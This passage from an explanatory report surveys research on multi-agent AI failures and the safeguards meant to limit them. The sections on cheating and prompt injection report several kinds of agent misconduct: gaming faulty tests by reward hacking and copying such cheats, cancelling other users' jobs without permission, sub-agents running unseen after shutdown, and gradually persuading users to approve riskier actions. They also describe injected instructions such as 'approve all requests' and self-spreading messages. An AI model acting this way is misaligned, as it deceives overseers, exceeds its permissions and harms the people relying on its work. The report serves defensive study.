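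The cheating also carried over to new work. When the second problem came with an empty record, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%). A firm might therefore limit the carry-over by starting a new agent for each task.

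To test how far cheating spreads from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid controlled only which agents neighboured the planted cheater, so this comparison is weaker causal evidence than the experiments with planted records. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat, so the spread evidently depends a great deal on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and it is unclear how often a first cheat would appear in an ordinary workplace.

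### Cheating learned in training

*Causal Evidence* used ordinary released models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) instead started with small open models that had learned during training to bypass a flawed automatic grader. They gave programs these models had written to other models as reference examples for new tasks. Given ten examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 85% of tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 17% and GPT-5.5 on fewer than 1%.

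The OpenAI models in Vaid's experiments copied readily and the Claude model did not, so the two studies together give no basis for ranking companies. Even GPT-5.5, which at first appeared more resistant, cheated in 25% of cases when its first attempt failed and it received the error report. Natural-language plans could also pass on the strategy. Models that never cheated with an honest planner sometimes did so when a cheating model wrote the plan.

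Hu and colleagues also derived a condition for cheating to grow from one agent to the next. Suppose each agent sees k programs that passed the grader, and a small share x of them are cheats. The chance of seeing one is about kx. Let θ be the chance that an agent submits a cheat after seeing one, and u the chance that it solves the task honestly when it sees none. The share of cheats among the programs it passes on is then roughly (kθ/u)x, so cheating grows if:

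R = kθ/u > 1

Suppose agents see five programs and copy a cheat 10% of the time. If they can solve 80% of tasks honestly, R is 0.63 and cheating dies out, but if they can solve only 40%, R is 1.25 and cheating grows. In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks cheating persisted in several chains and grew in some. A firm should therefore most closely watch tasks its agents are bad at, especially if they can pass the check without doing the work.

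A cheating agent may also get more work. Several orchestrators chose the cheating coder more often than an otherwise identical honest one, because they could see how often its programs had passed.

### When nobody takes responsibility

Agents in a team can also fail by omission. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software that decides whether to treat hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions called for catching at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them while discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide which to give up.

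The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all using the same model, and ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less with the other two models. On another task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a test of a single agent nor a test of a team on a different task would have predicted these results.

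Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished software on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often, and the gap fell to about four points once the analysis accounted for these behaviours.

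This evidence is only suggestive. The model that labeled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. The link was also weaker for the news recommender, and all the models were from Anthropic. Agents have good reason to stay within their assignments, as the PocketOS deletion showed, but these teams had no agent assigned to the whole system.

### One agent for everyone or one each

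The agents in the sepsis team at least shared a goal. Agents that work for different people may have to divide something that all of them want. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in 77 scenarios, comparing one agent that served every user with a team in which each user had an agent. The results for Claude Opus 5 include:

| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with messages |
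|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Time to merge code before a release | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, where the agents arranged shared meals and trips, a single agent honoured a user's specific request about twice as often as a team did.

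In the computing task, participation fell as teams grew. Among agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, 82% took some action in teams of four, but only 25% did in teams of 16. Some agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission. Episodes where this happened usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, so a good group result can hide unfair treatment of one user.

At the clinic, Opus 5 teams sometimes failed to book a patient in time when facts about the patient arrived over several calls. In 80% of these failures, one of the agents had ended up with all the facts. In the meal and travel tasks, other agents nearly always sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent read it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases.

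A single coordinator has access to everyone's wishes and can act on all of them, which makes it a useful benchmark. It is often an unrealistic alternative, though, because a firm would not want its supplier's agent to read its budget. The researchers used AI models to write the scenarios and judge some of the behaviour, but software scored the outcomes.

### Checking teammates too much or too little

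Agents in a team have to decide how much to rely on one another's work. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust as a reduction in checking. Four agents played a series of games in which each knew the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escaped if one agent volunteered and gave all four answers correctly. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. A wrong answer killed the volunteer, but if nobody volunteered in a round, the game eliminated an agent at random. Agents who escaped kept their remaining coins.

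Three of the agents used the model under test, and a script controlled the fourth. Chen compared how often each model checked after a run of reliable games with how often it checked with no memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks with a reliable teammate | Survival when the teammate sometimes failed | Killed by indecision | Killed by a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
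| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 44% | 56% | 0.6% |

(The last two columns are calculated from the survival rates and the reported causes of death.) Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking a teammate that had never been wrong, and more than half of its agents died because no agent committed to an answer. GPT-5.1 trusted more readily, and the share of its agents killed by wrong answers was about nine times as large as Gemini's. GPT-5.1 still won the most coins in every scenario.

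The game shows the harm of too much checking more clearly than the harm of too little, because hesitation leads to death and none of the models was reckless enough to do badly. A firm about to pay an invoice may lose almost nothing by waiting, but $50,000 by making a wrong payment. The puzzles were also simple, the models are now old, and each condition had only five or ten runs.

Trust depended on the timing of failures as well as their number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its later checks at a teammate that had failed twice in a row, but 24% at one whose two failures were several games apart, about the share that teammate would get if checks were spread evenly. An agent that makes occasional, widely spaced errors might therefore escape its teammates' attention.

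A newer test, *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), calculated the best decision in 324 scenarios from the stated costs and probabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly at all three steps in 314 of them. Other models often made checks that were not worth the cost. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to check, Claude Sonnet 5 checked 29 times. Of the 108 unnecessary checks by all seven models, 61 would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved the next decision. The models were given the exact probabilities and costs, which agents at work rarely have.

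### How malicious instructions spread

Prompt injection can spread through a team of agents because one agent's output is another's input. For example, an agent may read a document that contains a hidden instruction to approve all requests, then include the instruction, or a false approval based on it, in its report. The next agent receives the report as a message from another agent on its team, so a filter that checks only material from outside the firm does not check it. If an agent saves the instruction in its memory, the instruction can also influence later conversations.

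*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on six agents that analysed financial documents. When only written instructions protected the agents, attacks hidden in documents and other tool outputs succeeded 43% of the time, and attacks passed between agents succeeded 31% of the time. These figures are for whichever of three models did worst on each attack. The models were old and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

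Some messages also include an instruction to pass them on. If each contact has a 20% chance of spreading such a message, the number of affected agents will tend to grow when each one contacts more than five others. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that these messages could spread through small teams. They could also spread along chains of agents whose conversations were erased between meetings, because the agents had saved the messages in files. Harmful messages spread less well than harmless ones. Some models resisted completely, but greater capability did not guarantee resistance.

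The researchers call the risk real but currently limited. Their methods mostly failed on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. They found no very successful spread on a real network. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that refused several attempts to make it broadcast malicious instructions to others, though this is a single case.

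### Remedies for groups

| Remedy | Tested | Only proposed or still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Separated groups | Networks with fewer or more local links | Fully separate groups in a working organisation |
| Limited message formats | A combined check of format, content and length | The effect of limiting the format alone |
| Assigned responsibility | Safety leads, safety documents and team leads | A lead for agents with different owners |
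| Quarantine | Holding back unsigned messages and rejected code | Removing cheats from shared records; isolating a whole agent to stop the spread |
| Automatic halts | Detection of suspicious communication | Stopping a group after an alarm |

Separating agents into groups may limit how far bad conduct spreads, but the evidence is thin. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, self-spreading messages were much less successful when the first agent could reach the others only through one intermediary. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 26% of agents when neighbours were mostly linked to each other and 34% when links were random, but the difference was too small for the experiment to establish. Neither study tested complete separation. If the 200-agent firm split its agents into forty groups of five, a cheat could not pass directly between groups, but a shared code library or memory would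 reconnect them.

**Limited message formats.** Paul and Nandy checked every message for the expected format, signs of an instruction and excessive length. This cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 43% to 9.5% but did nothing against attacks between agents, which still succeeded 31% of the time. A narrow format can keep an essay out of a field meant for an invoice number, but it can't ensure that the number is right. It would also do little against cheating in code, where the message is the program itself.

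**Assigned responsibility.** This has the best evidence. In the sepsis experiment, the average gains in safety score over an ordinary team were:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points |
| Safety document written by the project manager | 15 points |
| One coder made responsible for the safety of the whole system | 26 points |
| Safety lead and document together | 32 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points |

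The gain from group chat could be due to chance. Only the safety lead and the document together worked reliably across models. Even with both, Opus 4.6 scored eight points below a single agent on the news recommender. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. The safety lead had authority to change any coder's work, so an attacker might do more damage by diverting it than by diverting an ordinary coder.

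A lead also helped Paliskara and colleagues' agents share a computing budget, even when it could only advise the others. When told to rank jobs by value, teams of four or eight users did better than a single coordinator. But when agents were ordering meals or booking trips, letting only a lead place the order was no better than rerunning failed cases. Those teams failed because agents left messages unread. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 cases, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. At the clinic, clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from relatives raised success from 71% to 95%. A firm therefore needs to find out why a team fails before choosing a remedy.

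When agents belong to different companies, there may be no one with the authority to appoint a lead. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures between agents fall outside any single organisation's controls. The companies would have to agree on a lead or a common procedure before their agents interacted.

**Warnings.** In Vaid's experiments, one cheater led 61 of 80 teammates to cheat. One warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Timing was critical. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. A warning in the shared record rather than the chat barely helped. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions gave almost complete protection, even when they tried to write messages that would overcome it.

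**Quarantine.** Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and asks whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop agents from copying them. Neither idea has been tested yet. Hu and colleagues tested a model that reviewed code before delivery. It blocked most cheats but also rejected some honest solutions. Most reviewing models let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the automatic tests, so hiding that result from the reviewer is an easy improvement.

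In Paul and Nandy's system, agents set aside any message without a valid signature, which reduced successful attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. This result is puzzling because an agent that has already followed a malicious instruction can still sign its own messages, and signatures in ATI, the identity system described earlier, made almost no difference to prompt injection. Paul and Nandy report that all their defences together cut successful attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%, but the rates they give for each kind of attack average about 3.2%. They tested only a fixed set of attacks.

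**Automatic halts.** None of these experiments tested stopping a whole group of agents. Paul and Nandy's monitor, which looks for unusual message patterns, cut attacks that manipulate the orchestrator from 28% to 4.5%, so it could plausibly be used to trigger a halt. The circuit breaker that Tomašev and colleagues propose for chains of delegation remains untested.

False alarms would be a serious obstacle. Paul and Nandy's message check wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. If the 200-agent firm's agents exchanged 10,000 messages a day, it would raise about 230 false alarms. If each one halted a group of five, every group would stop about six times a day. Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce false halts to roughly one every eight days across the firm, if the alarms were independent. But it would also let at least two suspicious messages through before the group stopped, and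 two messages may be enough to reach half the other agents in a group of five.

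## How safeguards must grow with the number and autonomy of agents

The message check that would raise 230 false alarms a day in the 200-agent firm would raise 2,300 if the firm had 2,000 agents, each exchanging messages at the same rate. The resources needed for some safeguards grow much faster than the number of agents, while those needed for others hardly grow. Several of the less demanding safeguards depend on something all the agents share, such as one classifier or one issuer of credentials, so a single fault can affect every agent at once.

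### How the cost of each safeguard grows

The figures below assume that each agent takes 50 consequential actions a day, as before.

| Safeguard | Cost grows with | 200 agents | 2,000 agents | What it comes to depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every action | Actions | 25 reviewers | 250 reviewers | Reviewers' attention |
| A classifier decides on every action | Actions | 10,000 decisions a day | 100,000 decisions a day | One classifier model |
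| A person decides only the hard cases | Actions | 44 decisions a day | 440 decisions a day | A few reviewers, and the software that picks the cases |
| Random audit to measure the error rate | Precision wanted | 500 checks a day | 500 checks a day | A truly random sample |
| Private agreement between every two agents | Pairs of agents | 19,900 agreements | 1,999,000 agreements | Every pair keeping its terms up to date |
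| Credentials from a common issuer | Agents | 200 credentials | 2,000 credentials | The issuer |
| Testing every group of three agents | Groups of three | 1.3 million groups | 1.3 billion groups | Tests that resemble real work |

A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many agents form about 100 times as many pairs. A firm doesn't need private agreements among its own agents, but 200 agents with 200 different owners would need 19,900 agreements if each pair settled its own terms. If the owners all accept one set of rules and one issuer vouches for every agent, the work grows only in proportion to the number of agents. The owners then depend on the issuer. If credentials last an hour and the issuer is down for two, every agent's credentials will expire before the issuer is back. Longer-lasting credentials would survive the outage, but a thief could also use a stolen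 one for longer.

Having people review only the hard cases saves much of their time, but the time needed still grows with the number of actions. At five minutes each, 440 decisions a day would take about 37 hours. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the firm slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. One reviewer who makes 80 such decisions in a working day could support about 360 agents, or about 230 if the firm capped the load at 50 decisions to limit fatigue.

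Testing is the hardest safeguard to scale, because the number of situations a group of agents can get into grows far faster than the group. Each test also needs repeating, because the same starting point can lead to different results. A firm can reduce this work by standardising on a few agent designs. With five designs, there are only 15 kinds of pair to test, however many copies are running, but each flaw then appears in more copies. Tests of pairs would also miss problems that appear only in large groups, such as a false claim that dies out among five agents but spreads among 50. Reid and colleagues suggest starting in a sandbox with a few agents and a few permitted actions, then adding more as confidence in the controls grows.

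Tomašev and colleagues note that a central orchestrator also has a limited span of control, set by computing power and response time, and is a single point of failure. They would let agents bid for tasks instead. This removes the bottleneck, but a task might then pass back and forth between barely qualified agents, so they suggest waiting periods and rising fees for repeated hand-offs.

One proposal for long chains of delegation is for each agent to monitor only the next one and sign a report on it. The work per agent then stays about the same as the chain grows, but the first agent has to trust every report below it. If each report were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five reports in a chain would be right only about 77% of the time.

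### Combining safeguards in the 200-agent firm

No single safeguard stops all ten of the firm's daily serious errors, so the firm uses several. Suppose that limits on authority miss half of the errors, the classifier misses 17% and later checks miss half. All three are assumptions. The 17% comes from Anthropic's tests on coding agents and may not apply to this firm, and the other two figures are only illustrative. If the misses are independent, the number of errors that escape all three each day is:

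10 × 0.5 × 0.17 × 0.5 = 0.425

Far more errors get through if the safeguards miss the same ones. In the worst case, the other two safeguards miss everything the classifier misses, and 1.7 errors a day remain, as many as with the classifier alone. In an intermediate case, half of the classifier's misses escape all three safeguards for a common reason, such as a vague request, and the other two safeguards fail independently on the rest.

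| How far the misses overlap | Errors left per day, 200 agents | Errors left per day, 2,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 0.4 | 4 |
| Half of the classifier's misses escape everything | 1.0 | 10 |
| As far as possible | 1.7 | 17 |

Nobody ever catches these errors. If the safeguards missed errors independently, about 0.85 errors a day would get past the first two and take effect, and the later checks would find half of them.

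If the firm runs ten times as many agents and changes nothing else, it suffers ten times the harm. To prevent that increase through safeguards alone, it must cut their combined miss rate from 4.25% to 0.425%. A fourth safeguard that missed 10% of errors would be enough if its misses were independent of the others. If they overlapped as far as possible, it would reduce the 17 remaining errors only to ten. The firm could also reduce the agents' serious errors from one in 1,000 actions to one in 10,000, or limit the damage each error can do. Neither approach depends on the safeguards failing independently, but the firm would still have to show that the improvement is real.

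Relying on one classifier adds another risk. If a faulty update made the classifier allow everything, the smaller firm would miss 2.5 errors a day and the larger one 25, about six times as many as before. Either firm can reduce this risk by running a new version alongside the old one and comparing their decisions before switching.

### Actions that the safeguards never see

The calculation also assumes that every action passes through the classifier. If the classifier covers a share v of the actions and misses a share m of the errors it sees, and errors are equally common elsewhere, its overall miss rate is:

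1 − v(1 − m)

With 90% coverage, a classifier with a 17% miss rate misses about 25% of all errors. Even a perfect classifier would miss the 10% outside its coverage. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents was incomplete, and OpenAI has since extended it.

The share of agents that a firm monitors can shrink as agents multiply, for example when a team connects a new agent to its own tools or when agents start other agents. If each of a firm's 200 agents can start nine sub-agents, the firm can end up with 2,000 agents without anyone deciding to run that many. Some may also keep running after their task is done. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that continue, unseen, after someone shuts down the agent that started them. They recommend that a shutdown also stop every agent further down the chain, that agents expire after a set time, and that the system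 cap how many can run at once. A firm should therefore compare the list of agents it monitors with the list of agents using its systems.

### A rule for widening autonomy

A firm that can't keep adding reviewers has to let agents take some actions without approval. It should decide this separately for each type of action, because an agent that formats reports well has shown little about its payments. Let u be the upper bound on the failure rate, h the harm from one failure and c the loss the firm will accept per action. The agent can act without review when:

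u × h ≤ c

After n clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so the firm needs at least 3h/c clean trials. Suppose the firm sets c at $1, the cost of the review it would save, and the agents take 1,000 actions of each type a day.

| Type of action | Harm from one failure | Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting a report | $5 | 20% | 15 | Less than a day |
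| Small refund | $200 | 0.5% | 600 | Less than a day |
| Payment to a known supplier | $5,000 | 0.02% | 15,000 | 15 days |
| Payment to a new account | $50,000 | 0.002% | 150,000 | 150 days |

People have to check every one of these trials carefully. The last trial would take 150 days, but only 75 days passed between the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a firm that always wanted the newest model would never finish it. Such a firm should keep approving such payments, or cap them at a lower amount.

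With c fixed at $1 per action, the total loss the firm accepts still grows with the number of actions. To keep the daily total below a fixed amount while its agents take ten times as many actions, the firm needs a failure rate one-tenth as high and ten times as many clean trials to show it. Ten times as many agents can complete those trials in the same time, but the reviewers have ten times as much to check.

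### Withdrawing autonomy

After an incident, the firm should pause that type of action for every agent with the same model and tools until it knows the cause, because a shared fault may already be repeating elsewhere. One failure doesn't prove the original decision was wrong, since the firm would expect six in 30 days at the tolerable rate for payments to known suppliers. Eleven or more would be good evidence that the true rate is higher, because that many would occur only about 4% of the time at the tolerable rate. If a single failure does more harm than the firm assumed, the firm should withdraw the permission regardless of the count, because the calculation used the wrong value of h.

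Withdrawing autonomy from agents also requires people to review their actions. Restoring review for 1,000 actions a day takes two or three reviewers at short notice, and ten times as many agents would take 25. Without these reviewers the work has to wait, so a firm that has let all of its reviewers go may be reluctant to withdraw autonomy even when the evidence clearly supports doing so.

A change to the agent calls for new tests even if nothing has gone wrong. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though a minor change might need only a quick review.

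The environment can also change without the firm doing anything. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a booking agent passes its tests in a market with a handful of other agents, but six months later it must compete with dozens for the same slots. This is another reason to repeat tests regularly.

Feng and colleagues would decide which level of autonomy to certify by having the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then giving it more help in each round until its score reaches a chosen threshold. This measures how little help the agent needs to succeed, but not how much harm it does when it fails, so a firm would need more evidence to justify giving the agent more autonomy.

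### Published levels of autonomy

Several scales describe how much freedom an agent has. Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington define five levels by the user's role. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-level scale developed at ExxonMobil.

| Level | User's role, University of Washington scale | Human's role, ExxonMobil scale |
|---|---|---|
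| 1 | Operator: directs the work, with help from the agent | Hands on: calls the agent for single tasks |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | Instructions on: receives advice and takes all actions |
| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback while the agent leads | Eyes on: supervises actions that need approval, a way to undo them or other protection |
| 4 | Approver: resolves obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Mind on: sets goals and limits but approves no single action |
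| 5 | Observer: can read the logs and switch the agent off | Mind off: sets policies, within which the agent decides |

The same number can mean different things on the two scales. A level 4 agent on the first scale asks before it makes a large payment, but a level 4 agent on the second can take even irreversible actions without asking. A firm that buys a "level 4" agent should find out which actions require approval. On the first scale, the "user" can also be another agent, so a sub-agent that constantly consults its orchestrator has a low level of autonomy even if no person is involved.

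An agent's autonomy level may also be a weaker guide to risk than it appears. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can complete a dangerous task after a simple user approval may be about as risky as one that needs no approval. The difference in risk depends on how carefully the user reviews the request, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Other scales tie autonomy more closely to ability. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) ranks systems from those that can do one automated task to those that can do a range of them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. This is a problem for a firm deciding what to permit an agent to do, because a better benchmark score could raise the agent's autonomy level without any evidence that its errors have become less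 harmful.

In ExxonMobil's procedure, reviewers first assess what a system can do, which sets the highest level of autonomy they may allow. They then lower the level until the risk is acceptable, and send the system back for redesign if even level 1 is too risky. They assess the system as a whole because agents that each complete only single tasks may together pursue an open-ended goal.

Zheng and colleagues describe two uses of the procedure. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work at level 4, but the company runs it at level 3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could work at level 3, but it only gives advice because its conclusions are hard to verify and engineers can't undo installing the wrong equipment deep in a well. The company can change a system's level without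 reassessing what the system can do. Zheng and colleagues expect most systems to stay at levels 1 to 3. They report no incident rates, so the examples don't show whether the procedure prevents harm.

### Official guidance

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be less risky. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* notes that the agencies favour deploying agents in stages over a large launch.

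The agencies also warn against checking permissions only once. In one of their scenarios, a firm gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and never reviews that access. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent.

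Singapore's framework for agentic AI leaves more room for consequential work. Under the framework, organisations should choose suitable uses, limit agents' autonomy and access, and set checkpoints that require human approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. The framework also recommends testing both whole workflows and systems of several agents, then limiting the initial rollout to some users or features, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. A May 2026 update added case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and people's tendency to trust automated output too much, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

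Both approaches support widening autonomy gradually, but they would probably treat the firm's $50,000 payments differently. Under the five countries' advice, an agent should not make them. Singapore's framework would let an agent prepare such a payment for a person to approve. The stricter advice seems sensible for operators of critical infrastructure, one of its intended audiences, but it would rule out much of the office work that firms want agents to do.

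### Rare disasters

The main objection to widening autonomy gradually is that a good record is weak evidence about very rare failures. Suppose one action in a million would cost the firm $10 million. The expected loss is $10 per action, ten times what the firm accepts, yet the agent has an 86% chance of completing 150,000 trials without such a failure. To show that the risk was tolerable, the firm would need 30 million trials without a failure, which would take about 82 years at 1,000 a day.

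An agent's track record is even less informative if the agent behaves differently when more is at stake, like a supplier that fills small orders and then keeps the money for a large one. Reid and colleagues call this "last-mile betrayal". Feng and colleagues also ask how to detect an agent that gradually persuades an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. A clean record would not distinguish such an agent from a reliable one until it was too late.

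A firm can partly answer the objection by setting h to the worst harm the permission allows instead of the typical harm. This gives the firm a reason to reduce that harm before giving agents more autonomy. If a hard limit on the agents' combined payments caps any loss at $50,000, the firm needs 150,000 clean trials instead of 30 million. Some harms, such as the release of confidential data, have no natural ceiling. For these, the firm would have to keep human approval or withhold the permission, however long the agents' clean record.

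Reid and colleagues describe the same difficulty for people who approve new systems. Conventional risk assessment requires a list of everything a system may do, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. They suggest that a firm might approve the agent's plans one at a time, or treat the agent like an apprentice and collect evidence over time, though the agent, unlike an apprentice, cannot be held responsible for its mistakes.

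### Safeguards at each governance tier

So far, the firm has controlled all its agents. When other organisations' agents take part, it loses direct control of some safeguards. The table draws on Reid and colleagues' analysis.

| Safeguard | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The firm tests the whole system | Members test their agents together | The firm tests its own agents against simulated attackers |
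| Approval | The firm decides for every agent | Each member decides for its own agents, and the rules can add a cooling-off period | The firm decides for its own agents only |
| Limits on authority | The firm sets them all | Each member sets its own, and the shared platform can impose quotas | The firm limits its own agents only |
| Identity | The firm issues credentials | Members use a shared identity system | Some owners adopt voluntary standards |
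| Records | The firm keeps a complete log | Each member signs its part of a shared log | The firm has only its own log |
| Recourse | The firm corrects the problem itself | The rules set out how to settle disputes | The firm may have to find the owner and go to court |
| Emergency stop | The firm can stop every agent | The platform can pause the shared environment | The firm can stop only its own agents |

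Under shared rules, a firm can become unable to correct a mistake on its own. In one example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then notices the mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes the deal above the new limit. A manager could cancel the order if the deal were inside one organisation, but here the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the agent committed would have prevented the purchase, and a cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to withdraw.

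Some safeguards work only if everyone has to use them. A firm that limits its own agents' use of a shared resource leaves more for competitors that don't, so whoever runs the platform has to set quotas for everyone. The platform may also be the only party that can see a problem developing. If thousands of shopping agents respond to the same small price cut, they may all switch to one seller, which then raises its price, so they all switch again. The market becomes unstable even though each agent is doing its job. The platform could require a short delay before each switch, or pause trading when too many agents switch at once.

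With no common authority, a firm has two main options. It can restrict its agents to narrow tasks in which even a hostile counterpart could do little harm, such as answering questions from a product catalogue. Or it can let them do more and rely on voluntary standards to identify whom they are dealing with. Payment companies already provide part of this identification. For example, Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase for a cardholder.

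Outside such schemes, the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of people behind them. Security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Reid and colleagues see Let's Encrypt as a possible model. It is a free, automated service that issues certificates to websites, and it made secure connections nearly universal. Agents have no equivalent, and no organisation has both the standing and the funding to create one.

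An emergency stop across several platforms would be harder still, because a malicious instruction may pass through a registry, an identity provider and a marketplace owned by different companies, none of which can stop it alone. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and a software registry can withdraw a faulty tool, but no standards body has brought the operators of these platforms together to agree on a procedure. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted a service many other companies depended on.
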